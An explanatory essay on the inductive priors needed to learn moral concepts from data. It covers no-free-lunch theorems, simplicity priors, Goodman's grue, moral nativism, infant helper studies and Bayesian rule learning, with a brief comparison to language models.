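# What a Learner Must Assume Before It Can Learn Moral Concepts from Data

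## What does it mean to need a prior, and why does every learner need one?

A moral concept is a category such as *wrong*, *fair* or *obligatory*. A learner that has the concept can apply it to new cases roughly as competent people do. Children acquire such concepts within a few years from a limited number of scoldings, stories and examples. Language models, which are programs trained on very large bodies of text, can now sort many acts into right and wrong in ways that people recognise. Both kinds of learner generalise beyond their examples, but the examples alone never determine how, because different generalisations fit them equally well. A learner therefore needs something else that favours some of these generalisations over others, which computer scientists call an inductive prior or inductive bias. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which priors a learner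 of moral concepts needs, and whether any of them must be specifically about morality.

### Sixteen acts

Suppose a learner describes every act by four yes/no features: whether it hurts someone, whether the agent intended the result, whether it breaks a promise, and whether the person affected consented. These features distinguish 2⁴ = 16 kinds of act. A teacher labels ten of them "wrong" or "permitted" and then asks about an eleventh.

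For this learner, a moral rule is any way of labelling all sixteen acts as wrong or permitted, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. The ten labels eliminate all but 2⁶ = 64, one for each way of labelling the other six acts. Each of those six acts is wrong under 32 of the remaining rules and permitted under the other 32, so the learner still has no idea how to label it. Five more labels would not help with the last act, because two rules would remain, one under which it is wrong and one under which it is permitted.

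Now suppose the learner considers only conjunctions, rules under which an act is wrong if it has certain features and lacks certain others. A conjunction can require, exclude or ignore each of the four features, so there are 3⁴ = 81 of them. The empty rule, under which nothing is wrong, brings the total to 82. These rules make up the learner's hypothesis space, the set of rules it can consider.

Suppose the teacher's rule is that hurting someone without consent is wrong. The ten labelled acts include an accidental injury that broke no promise and a deliberate injury that broke one, both done without consent and both labelled wrong. A conjunction that covers both acts can't mention intention or promises, because the acts differ on them. That leaves four candidate rules: hurting without consent is wrong, hurting is wrong, anything without consent is wrong, and everything is wrong. A permitted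 act that hurt a consenting person, such as surgery, rules out "hurting is wrong" and "everything is wrong". A permitted act that hurt nobody but was done without consent rules out "anything without consent is wrong". These four labels leave only the teacher's rule, which determines the label of every other act, so the other six labels were unnecessary.

The restriction to conjunctions did this without extra data, but it could also have been a mistake. If the community also condemns promise-breaking, whether or not anyone gets hurt, its rule contains an "or" and is not among the 82 rules. This learner will never learn it, however long the teacher continues teaching.

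The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the argument in general form in his 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. If a learner considers every possible rule and rejects only those that conflict with its data, half of the remaining rules will accept any case it has not seen and half will reject it, so the learner can only memorise. Riddle (1998), in lecture notes on concept learning, defines a learner's inductive bias as a minimal set of assertions that, together with the examples, yield its classifications. The conjunction learner needs only the assertion that the true rule is among the 82. Noam Chomsky made a similar argument about grammar. Every child hears a different sample of speech, and each sample fits many grammars, yet children in one community converge on the same grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of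 Cognition* (2012) explains that this suggests children have some prior information that narrows the hypothesis space.

### Why the choice of features matters

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman found a version of the problem that better rules of inference cannot solve. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same evidence, but the first implies that emeralds first examined after *t* will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

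The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why we can't dismiss "grue" as a rigged word just because its definition mentions a time. If we take "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as the basic words, then the definition of "green" has to mention *t*: a thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does so and it is bleen. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no test of grammatical or logical form will pick out the sensible one.

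The sixteen acts have the same weakness. Suppose an act is *mismatched* if it hurts someone or the person affected consented, but not both. A learner that uses "mismatched" in place of "consented" can still tell all sixteen acts apart, but it can express different rules as conjunctions. The rule "acts without consent are wrong", which needed only one condition before, becomes "an act is wrong if it hurts someone and is mismatched, or if neither is true", which no conjunction can express. "Mismatched" is no more artificial than "consented", because a learner that began with "mismatched" would have to define consent as the case where exactly one of "hurts" and "mismatched" holds. Choosing the features therefore determines much of the prior.

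Goodman's answer was that people favour "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in far more past predictions. This describes the habit without justifying it. It is still suggestive for moral learning, because a child who has made few predictions of her own must get her entrenched vocabulary from others, and a learner that adopts a community's words (*promise*, *theft*, *consent*) also adopts part of its prior.

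### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

The learner with ten labels still has six acts to judge. Whatever six answers it gives, one of the 64 possible truths makes all of them right, six make five right, fifteen make four right, twenty make three right, fifteen make two right, six make one right and one makes none right. Averaged over all 64, it gets three answers right. This is true of the conjunction learner, a learner that tosses a coin and a learner that reverses every verdict of the conjunction learner.

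In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved the general result, the best known of the no-free-lunch theorems. All learning methods do equally well when their errors on cases outside the training data are averaged over every possible target, with each target weighted equally. The same is true of methods for choosing between learning methods. Cross-validation, the standard one, tests several candidates on held-out data and keeps the best, but keeping the worst does just as well on this average.

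This result would make learning hopeless if all 64 truths were equally likely. Giving them equal weight amounts to assuming that the label of each unseen act is a fair coin toss, unconnected with anything the learner has observed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, endorse an objection that critics raised soon after the first proofs. Learning is impossible by definition in such a universe, they agree, so it is hardly surprising that all methods tie there. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving things about other distributions and does not claim that it describes our universe. His more informative result is a formula for expected performance. For each possible target, it multiplies a number describing how the method behaves on that target by the target's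 probability, then adds up the products. A method therefore does well to the extent that its behavior suits the more probable targets.

Researchers disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Wolpert holds that anyone who prefers one method to another must defend a particular distribution of problems. Observing that the real distribution is not uniform is not enough, he argues, because it could be non-uniform in a way that favours the rival method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has given no reason to put a uniform distribution, or any objective distribution, over possible worlds. They accept the weaker claim that for every method that goes from data alone to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. But they add that many standard algorithms were never meant to run on data alone. Such an algorithm also takes a hypothesis space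 that someone chose for the problem, and it can be justified relative to that choice.

Both sides accept the weaker statement that a learner working from data alone must have some bias, and the question about morality requires nothing stronger. It does not follow that a learner of moral concepts must have a *moral* bias, which would need a separate argument.

### Simplicity is also a prior

The most popular candidate for a prior that would work in every subject is a preference for simple hypotheses. Simplicity is usually measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that outputs a given string. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. So almost all the labellings in Wolpert's average are patternless, whereas real datasets compress well, as Goldblum, Finzi and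 colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They also found that neural networks favour simplicity. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate, and so did untrained networks of the same type with random weights. Image-recognition networks given tables of airline delays rearranged as pictures still favoured the correct labels over random ones.

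Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many subjects. They did not test moral judgements, but the same preference should help somewhat there too, because people often agree about cases they have never discussed, which would be very strange if moral labels had no pattern.

Rejecting the uniform distribution does not free a learner from needing a prior. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) openly treats the problem as a choice of prior, and uses Kolmogorov complexity to find a more reasonable one than the uniform distribution. Wolpert comments that work of this kind assumes a particular prior and then shows that some methods beat others under it, which his theorem allows.

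Unlike a flat restriction to simple rules, a preference for them lets the learner discover that its assumption was wrong. Suppose the learner of the sixteen acts divides half its initial confidence equally among the 82 simple rules and the other half equally among all 65,536 labellings. After the ten labels described earlier, the one surviving conjunction outweighs the 64 remaining arbitrary labellings combined by 1,024 to 82, and the learner can be about 96 per cent confident of its verdict on each remaining act. Had no conjunction fitted the labels, all the weight would have passed to the arbitrary labellings, and the odds on each remaining act would have returned to even. Goodman's problem remains, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Changing languages alters all lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters with a great deal of data but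 may determine what the learner concludes from ten examples.

### From general priors to moral ones

Nativists hold that a capacity depends on innate structure specific to it, while empiricists hold that it comes from general learning from experience. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) argues that the two views differ in degree. A mind with no structure at all would learn nothing, and even the behaviourists, the most austere empiricists of the last century, assumed a rich supply of reflexes and attentional biases. The two sides disagree about how specialised the innate structure is. Buckner describes a range from a memory that can store anything to a prey detector that responds only to flies and controls only the tongue. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke propose a handful of broad innate concepts, such as object, agent and number. The philosophers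 Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis propose a much longer list that includes kinship, disease, norms and morality.

For a learner of moral concepts, the candidates run roughly like this, from the most general to the most specific:

| Candidate prior | What the learner expects | Where else it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Rules with short descriptions | Everywhere |
| Objects, causes, agents | Events in which someone does something to someone | Most of everyday life |
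| Minds | People who act on goals and beliefs | Language, trade, games |
| Norms | Rules that a whole group follows and enforces | Etiquette, law, sport |
| The form of moral rules | Rules that forbid acts and not outcomes | Perhaps law |
| Moral content | Unprovoked harm is wrong | Nowhere else |

The innate moral principles that some nativists attribute to children belong in the last two rows of the table. The assumptions in the rows above are easy to overlook. A learner that already describes acts in terms of injury, intention, promises and consent, as the one with sixteen acts did, has many of the assumptions in the middle rows before it starts learning.

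### A test for "needed"

A learner needs a prior if, with the data held fixed, removing that prior makes learning fail. A set of priors is minimal if the learner needs every member of it. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, describe a similar test for language, called an ablation, in which researchers remove a supposed advantage, train the learner, and see whether it still acquires the target. In the example of the sixteen acts, if we remove the restriction to conjunctions but keep the ten labels, the learner's verdicts on new acts fall to even odds. If we then add the softer preference for simplicity, they recover. So there can be several minimal sets, and a learner may need *some* prior of a certain strength without needing any particular one.

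Success in such an experiment is more informative than failure. If an artificial learner succeeds without the supposed advantage, and has no other advantage that people lack, then people could in principle learn without it too. If the learner fails, the cause may be the lack of something else, such as eyesight or conversation. Warstadt and Bowman also warn that people may still have a bias that they don't need. An animal born knowing something useful has a head start over one that has to learn it, so evolution may make knowledge innate even when animals could learn it from experience.

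The condition about fixed data matters because more data can stand in for a prior. A learner restricted to conjunctions can manage with four well-chosen labels, while an unrestricted learner needs all sixteen, which leaves nothing to predict. Warstadt and Bowman estimated in 2022 that the most effective language models trained on roughly a thousand times as much language as a child receives, and noted that models performed worse when trained on less. The gap has since narrowed for grammar. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a competition in which entrants trained models on a small corpus that included children's books and speech addressed to children. On a standard test of syntax, the winners beat models trained on trillions of words, which suggests that better design can stand in for data. Any claim that a learner does not need some moral prior is therefore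 incomplete until it specifies how much data the learner gets and of what kind. More data cannot replace every prior, however, since no number of emeralds examined before *t* will decide between green and grue.

A prior that a learner needs may also come from earlier learning. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) reports training a neural network on many practice tasks drawn from a Bayesian model, a statistical learner with strong and explicit assumptions. The network then began new tasks with the Bayesian model's biases, which no one had written into its design. Whether a learner needs a prior is a separate question from whether the prior was there from the start, and people who argue about innateness often confuse the two.

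### Three things that "learning morality" can mean

The test requires specifying what is to be learned as well as the data. "Learning morality" can mean learning at least three different things, and a prior needed for one may be useless for another.

The teacher of the sixteen acts wanted the learner to sort acts as people do. The data are labelled cases, and success means labelling new ones as competent people would. An anthropologist can do this for a community even if she finds its morals repellent.

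Inferring what someone values is a different task, usually done without labels. The learner observes a person's policy, a rule for what the person does in each situation, and tries to infer their reward function, which represents what they value by assigning a number to each situation or action. Suppose a woman turns down a better job in another city. She may want to stay near her parents, dread moving, or have misread the offer. Here too, a no-free-lunch result shows that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how well they pursue it.

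Whether a learner acts on the moral concepts it has learned depends on its own policy. A competent swindler understands dishonesty well, probably better than his victims do, but he lacks a moral disposition, which is a tendency to judge or act in a certain moral way without being told to. This distinction matters in practice for language models because developers train them in stages. A base model is trained only to predict text, and fine-tuning is further training of that model on chosen examples, preferences or rewards. A base model may complete the sentence "Cheating your grandmother out of her savings is" with a suitable word, such as "wrong". But if it is given the first half of a letter to the grandmother from someone who is cheating her in this way, it will write the second half.

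## Do children need innate moral principles?

Moral nativists hold that part of a child's prior is about morality itself, either the form of moral rules or their content. Their main argument is that children know more about right and wrong than anyone has shown them. Chomsky's argument about grammar works the same way and is easier to follow.

### The argument from grammar

To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who heard only simple pairs like this could infer either that the first "is" in the sentence moves or that the "is" of the main clause moves. The two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry", where moving the first "is" produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children rarely make this kind of error. Chomsky argued that a child could go years without hearing a sentence that shows which rule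 is right, and that she must therefore expect from the start that grammatical rules apply to phrases rather than strings of words.

Philosophers call this a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. *Origins of Moral Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, breaks it into six steps, which go roughly like this:

1. Children acquire some piece of knowledge.
2. To learn it from data alone, they would need certain crucial evidence.
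3. They do not get that evidence.
4. So they do not learn it from data alone.
5. Children acquire everything either from data alone or with innate help.
6. So they acquire this knowledge with innate help.

The argument is less well supported in linguistics than its fame suggests. The linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz concluded in 2002 that it had no good example yet, and the lecture notes list only one success since then, an experiment on what 18-month-olds know about syntax.

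Step 5 also makes the conclusion too easy to reach. No learner works from data alone, so an empiricist can accept that children have some innate help, such as a preference for simple rules. In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz states a version of the argument that would favour nativism over empiricism, in which children know a rule at a certain age but have not had enough data to pick it out from the alternatives by general-purpose learning. Their innate help would then have to be specific to morality.

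### Two distinctions that hardly anyone teaches

Susan Dwyer, Marc Hauser and John Mikhail used the argument against empiricist accounts of moral development, as Nielsen (2013) recounts in *It's Complicated*. Dwyer's example is the difference between moral rules and conventions. Psychologists test whether children recognise it by asking them if an act would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it. Children typically answer that hitting would still be wrong but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine. They also tend to treat hitting as more serious and to explain why it is wrong by pointing to the victim. According to Dwyer, children begin to draw this distinction between the ages of two and three, although parents punish both kinds of misbehaviour and don't explain the difference. Children all over the world also seem to end up with the same distinction, even though parents raise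 their children very differently.

Many people think it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. This distinction is the core of the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology. In the version that Nielsen quotes, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if the act is not bad in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good effect is weighty enough to justify the bad one. Few people hear of this doctrine, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman could not see how ordinary people would have learned it from examples either. He suggested that it might be innate.

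### What Mikhail thinks the mind computes

Mikhail, a legal scholar, developed a detailed theory of this kind, called universal moral grammar. A pair of trolley cases shows how it works. A runaway train is heading for five people. Ned can switch it onto a side track, but that track loops back to the main line, so the diversion alone will save nobody. The train will kill a heavy man standing on the loop, and his bulk will slow it long enough for the five to escape. Oscar faces the same choice, except that a heavy object on the loop will slow the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object.

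In an online study that Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues published in 2007, 56 per cent of respondents said Ned may throw the switch and 72 per cent said Oscar may. Ned and Oscar make the same movement, and in both cases one man dies and five people survive. To explain the difference, Mikhail proposes that people convert each story into a diagram of the action before they judge it. They put the events in order, work out which caused which, mark the effects as good or bad and infer what the agent intended. The stories do not mention intentions, so people assume by default that the agent is aiming at the good effect.

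The resulting diagram looks like a tree, with a trunk that runs from the agent's movement through each means to the goal, and branches for side effects. In Ned's case, the trunk consists of throwing the switch, turning the train, hitting the man, slowing the train, and saving the five. In Oscar's case, the train hits the object instead, and the man's death is on a branch. Mikhail then needs only a prohibition of battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent, and the principle of double effect. Ned's act is wrong because he commits battery as a means, whereas Oscar causes the same harm as a side effect, and saving five lives is enough to justify it.

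Most respondents who judged such cases differently could not give an adequate reason, which fits the idea that nobody had taught them a rule. But people also learn to ride bicycles without being able to state the principles involved. Even if the tree describes adult judgement perfectly, most of the abilities needed to build it are not specific to morality. Anyone watching a cook can tell that she wants soup and that the steamed-up window is a by-product. This ability to tell goals from side effects belongs with the priors about agents and minds. The specifically moral parts of Mikhail's theory are the category of battery and the rules that use it.

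Double effect on its own also makes only a fairly modest difference. In the same study, only 12 per cent of people approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the train, compared with 85 per cent for simply diverting the train towards one person. That gap of 73 points is much larger than the 16 points between Ned and Oscar, so most of people's reluctance to push probably comes from something else, perhaps the use of physical force. An investigation later found Hauser responsible for eight counts of scientific misconduct, but Nielsen knew of no problematic experiment that mattered for the nativist position.

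### How much do young children know?

Prinz doubts that the tests for moral rules pick out morality. Going to work naked is a serious offence, but it only breaks a convention. Eating the last cookie without offering to share it is morally wrong but trivial. Some Jews say that their dietary laws bind them only on God's authority, yet they do not regard these laws as mere etiquette. Sawing off one's own foot for no reason is serious and harmful, and no authority could make it sensible, but it isn't immoral. A child who passes the tests may therefore know something about harm and authority without having a separate category of moral rules.

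The evidence about double effect has a different weakness. Mikhail cites studies in which three- and four-year-olds use intentions to distinguish two acts with the same result. But telling deliberate harm from an accident is easier than telling Ned from Oscar, because both Ned and Oscar know that the man will die. A child could understand accidents without having any view about means and side effects.

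### What children hear

The third step of the argument is a claim about data, so researchers can check it against recordings. In *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*, Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008) searched transcripts of two children talking with adults at home between the ages of two and a half and five. They searched for words such as "good", "wrong" and "mean", and found 1,333 moral conversations. The children usually took an active part. They talked mainly about how other people behaved, chiefly to give or ask for reasons, to express feelings and to approve or disapprove. The recordings caught only part of the children's lives, so the children must have had many more such conversations.

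*Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger count. It used 44 collections of transcripts, with about 385,000 utterances by English-speaking children and 626,000 by their caretakers. Around 31,000 utterances, or 3 per cent, contained a word from a dictionary of some 2,000 moral terms. Because a word like "fair" can also mean a carnival, volunteers judged whether a sample of these utterances were moral, and a program extended their judgements to the rest. More than 95 per cent of one-year-olds' moral language concerned care and harm. By the age of six, fairness and cheating made up over 10 per cent, while loyalty and betrayal stayed below 2 per cent.

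These figures depend heavily on what counts as moral. The most common words include "help", and a toddler who asks for help with a shoe is not making a moral judgement. But parents often teach morality without using moral words, as when one says "sweetheart one's enough". When Ramezani and colleagues classified sentences without dictionary words, they found another 200,000 that seemed morally relevant, though they advise caution about this number because they trained their method on a different kind of sentence.

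They also tested whether these conversations contain enough information to generalise from. They trained simple classifiers on the children's moral sentences, then had the classifiers sort adults' tweets into moral and non-moral. Guessing would get half of these right. The classifiers got 62 to 63 per cent right using word meanings learned from large collections of adult text, but only 52 to 54 per cent when the word meanings also came from conversations between children and caretakers. The paper concludes that a learner can pick up moral concepts effectively from these conversations, which seems too strong given the second result. But that result doesn't support nativism either, because the classifiers averaged the meanings of the words in a sentence and so, unlike children, could not tell "Adam hit Sarah" from "Sarah hit Adam".

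A count of moral words also leaves out the evidence that matters most for Dwyer's argument, which is whether adults react differently to moral and conventional violations. Prinz cites several studies showing that parents tend to respond to moral violations by asserting their power and appealing to people's rights, and to breaches of convention by reasoning and appealing to social order. Researchers have seen this with three-year-olds, and have also found different styles of discipline for the two in Japan and India. Other children react differently too, laughing at a child who wears pyjamas to school but getting angry at one who starts fights. A child can therefore learn the distinction by copying how people treat each kind of rule, without needing anyone to explain it.

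The crucial evidence for learning double effect would be cases in which someone knowingly causes harm and adults excuse it because it was a side effect. For example, a father might tell his daughter that he knew the vacuum cleaner would wake the baby but had to clean up the broken glass. Counts of moral vocabulary do not measure how often children hear such excuses. Until someone counts the excuses themselves, both the nativist claim that children lack this evidence and the empiricist claim that they have plenty remain guesses.

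### How adults make the problem easier

How much evidence a learner needs also depends on who selects it. In the example of the sixteen acts, the learner could infer as much from four well-chosen labels as from ten labels. In *Moral Nativism*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that adults do something similar for children by organising their learning environment. Sterelny agrees with nativists that the ability to think about norms develops reliably and is probably an evolutionary adaptation, but finds no poverty-of-the-stimulus argument about morality persuasive.

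Parents can choose stories with obvious villains, step in when one child takes a toy from another by force, and ask how the other child feels. Their questions matter as well as their verdicts. *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, a doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment in which children aged four to five and a half discussed with a puppet how to divide things between people. The children made fairer decisions if the puppet disagreed with them or asked them to justify themselves. This experiment shows that conversation affects whether children use their idea of fairness, but not that they get the idea from conversation.

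Prinz tries to explain moral learning without assuming any specifically moral abilities. In his account, a person has a moral attitude to an act if she is disposed to feel guilty or ashamed when she does it and to blame others when they do it. Punishment and the withdrawal of affection make a child feel bad about certain acts, and Prinz thinks guilt develops from this feeling. The child learns how adults reason about different kinds of rules by imitating them. Because she can take other people's perspectives, she also gets angry on behalf of victims she has no connection with. None of these abilities needs to have evolved for morality. Prinz compares the result to a flea circus in which fleas appear to play ball because the trainer has coated the ball with a chemical that makes them instinctively push it away.

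An obvious objection is that children only commit childish offences. A girl may learn from experience not to bully, but nobody has ever punished her for embezzlement. Prinz replies that adults tell children not to harm others, and that children can apply this rule to new cases. This is plausible only if the child already groups acts by whether they harm someone. To see embezzlement as harm, she also has to understand property and deception. These are substantial assumptions, though most are about people and society in general. Shaun Nichols has proposed that ordinary statistical inference can supply much of the rest.

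Prinz also cites psychopaths, who have weak negative emotions, as evidence. The psychologist James Blair reported in 1995 that they failed to distinguish moral rules from conventions. If so, normal emotions may be necessary for learning the distinction. But in 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave offenders a test that left them less reason to fake their answers, and those with higher psychopathy scores did no worse overall. Perhaps psychopaths can sort acts much as other people do but do not care about the result. In that case the emotional training Prinz describes would explain moral motivation better than moral knowledge.

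### Infants, helpers and hinderers

The most direct test would be to raise a child without any moral guidance, which would be monstrous. The nearest thing to it in the literature is an anecdote about Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799. His teacher, the physician Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, once punished him for good work by dragging him towards a dark closet. Victor, who usually accepted punishment, fought back and bit him. Itard was delighted because he took this as proof that Victor had a sense of justice. Prinz points out that Itard had spent a long time punishing Victor for stealing, and that even rats can react violently when punishment suddenly replaces an expected reward.

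Infants offer a better test because they have had little time to learn. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom repeatedly showed six- and ten-month-olds a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. In some scenes a second shape pushed it up, and in others a third shape pushed it down. When an experimenter then offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. The preference disappeared when the shape on the hill had no eyes and did not move by itself, which suggested that the infants were not simply drawn to upward pushing. Hamlin later argued that at least some aspects of human morality are innate, because infants' evaluations do not seem to come from socialisation (quoted in *Origins of Moral Psychology*).

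Other laboratories had trouble getting the same result. In a related experiment by Hamlin and Wynn, puppets helped or hindered another puppet that was trying to open a box, and 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports that two separate teams repeated this experiment and neither found a reliable preference. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) describes a repeat of the hill experiment, using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, in which 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper.

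The largest attempt was ManyBabies 4, which involved 37 laboratories on five continents. Lucca and colleagues (2025) report in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that the laboratories tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. When the climber was a character, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper. When it was an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent preferred the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. With hundreds of infants, the study was very unlikely to miss a preference as strong as the one found in 2007 if it had been present under these conditions.

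The reason the preference was absent is less clear. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), who include both Hamlin and Lucca, write that the result could reflect the phenomenon itself, the particular method or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a more recent success with a different scenario, involving a ball. The experimenters recorded where infants looked instead of what they reached for, and suggest that looking may be the more sensitive measure. It may also be harder to interpret. McMillan and colleagues note that an infant may look longer at something because she likes it or because it surprises or confuses her.

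Nativists have therefore lost the best-known evidence that infants evaluate others before anyone could have taught them to. Dwyer's and Mikhail's arguments are unaffected, because they depend on what older children and adults know. Even if the preference for helpers turned out to appear later, that would not show that children learn it, since puberty also comes late and is not learned.

Even a perfect replication would have been weaker evidence for innate morality than the headlines implied. By six months, adults have helped an infant thousands of times, and she may have learned from this that helpers are good to have around. She may also reach for a helper because she wants a useful companion. Her choice would be evidence of a social preference, and perhaps of the beginnings of a moral disposition, but not of a concept of wrongness that she could apply to new cases.

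### Prepared learning

Some forms of nativism need much less evidence than the claim that children are born with moral rules. Prinz distinguishes innate traits by how flexible they are. Some insect behaviours are completely fixed. The blue-headed wrasse, a fish, can switch between two forms, male and female, when circumstances change. Starlings can learn an open-ended range of songs, but with an ability that evolved for learning songs.

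Fixed moral rules are the least plausible candidates for innate principles, because cultures differ so much. Prinz cites a survey in which only 44 per cent of societies had a taboo on incest within the immediate family, although most people avoid such incest anyway. In experiments where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses, Western players offer about 45 per cent on average, while the Machiguenga of Peru offer 26 per cent.

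A more flexible proposal is that children have innate templates, such as "don't harm *x* unless *P*", and that their culture fills in who is protected and what the exceptions are. Prinz objects that this explains little if a culture can put almost anything in place of *P*. Chomsky's theory of grammar has a similar structure, with fixed principles and a limited number of settings. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in a paper also called *Moral Nativism*, find little evidence that moral judgements work this way, but they think the ease with which people learn certain moral rules suggests that the brain is somehow prepared for them.

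Psychologists have found prepared learning in other animals. In experiments by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka, rhesus monkeys that had never seen a snake learned to fear toy snakes by watching videos of frightened monkeys. When the researchers edited the videos so that the frightened monkeys seemed to be reacting to flowers, the viewers did not learn to fear flowers. The monkeys had to learn their fear of snakes, but they needed less evidence for it than for a fear of flowers. A child prepared for morality in this way would learn some rules from a few examples and others only after much training. This prior resembles that of the learner that gave simple rules extra weight but could still abandon them with enough contrary evidence, and it is compatible with wide variation between cultures.

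The idea that children are prepared to learn moral rules would be hard to test with the rules they actually learn. A child may learn the rule against hitting faster than the rule against putting her elbows on the table, but hitting makes another child cry, which people find unpleasant from an early age. Prinz accepts that humans are innately sociable, that seeing others suffer distresses them and that they may be disposed to return favours. He only denies that these tendencies are moral in themselves. A defender of prepared learning could accept all this and argue that these tendencies prepare the child. To show that children have a further prior specifically about morality, researchers would have to teach them unfamiliar moral and non-moral rules with the same amount of training, the same punishments and equally upset victims, and find that they still learned the moral ones faster.

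## How far does general statistical inference get a learner of moral rules?

In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that children learn the main features of moral rules through the same statistical reasoning they use to learn words. He agrees with nativists that children draw distinctions nobody has explained to them, but he thinks children see and hear enough evidence to infer these distinctions.

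Nichols also disagrees with empiricists who, like Prinz, explain moral learning mainly through punishment and emotion. He points out that parents can simply tell a child a rule, so she doesn't need to discover it through painful experience. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, the philosopher Joshua May (2023) thinks that both instruction and experience of this kind matter. Parents tell children not to lie but seldom list the exceptions, so a child may learn about white lies by noticing that nobody punishes them and that hearing one doesn't hurt much.

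### Suspicious coincidences

Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, describes a study of how three- and four-year-olds learn words. Children who heard a new word used for one Dalmatian applied it to dogs in general, but those who heard it used for three Dalmatians applied it only to Dalmatians. Both meanings fit the three examples, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence for all three to be Dalmatians.

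Suppose that a hypothesis *h* covers |*h*| equally common cases, and that someone draws examples independently and at random from the cases the true hypothesis covers. If *h* is true, each particular example has a probability of 1/|*h*|, so *n* examples have a probability of 1/|*h*|ⁿ. If any example falls outside *h*, the probability is zero. This gives the size principle, which says that when two hypotheses both cover all the examples, the evidence favours the smaller one by a factor equal to the ratio of their sizes raised to the power *n*. By Bayes' theorem, the learner multiplies this factor by her prior odds.

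May illustrates the principle with a friend who picks a die at random from a collection of dice with six to ten sides. She rolls it 12 times and never gets more than 5. Any particular sequence of such rolls has a probability of 1/6¹² with a six-sided die and 1/10¹² with a ten-sided one, so the six-sided die is (10/6)¹², or about 459, times as likely. After a single roll, it would have been only 1.67 times as likely.

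This principle would have helped the learner of the sixteen acts, which still had four candidate rules after seeing two injuries without consent and needed two permitted acts to choose between them. The true rule, against hurting without consent, covers four acts. The rule against hurting and the rule against acting without consent cover eight each, and the rule against everything covers all sixteen. If the teacher draws her examples at random from the acts her rule forbids, and the learner starts with equal confidence in each rule, the two injuries make the true rule 64 per cent likely. Three more injuries without consent raise this to 94 per cent, without the teacher mentioning a permitted act. That matters because adults often tell children "No!" or "Don't!" but rarely explain which acts a rule doesn't cover.

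### Doing and allowing

Many moral rules forbid people to do something without requiring them to stop it from happening. Lopez gives the example of a boy whose parents scold him more for taking another child's cookie than for not sharing his own, although the other child is upset either way. Nichols explains the distinction by pointing out that the two possible rules are nested. Everything that breaks "do not do it" also breaks "do not let it happen", but some behavior breaks only the wider rule.

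Suppose a child in a nursery is learning a rule about toy towers. A narrow rule would forbid knocking a tower down, while a broad rule would also forbid failing to stop something else, such as a crawling baby, from doing so. Of 20 equally common kinds of incident that break the broad rule, eight involve the child knocking the tower down herself. A rebuke for knocking down a tower is therefore 20/8 = 2.5 times as likely under the narrow rule. After four such rebukes, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 2.5⁴, or about 39 to 1, and a child who started with even odds should be about 97 per cent confident in it. But a single rebuke for letting the baby knock a tower down would rule out the narrow rule, which doesn't forbid that.

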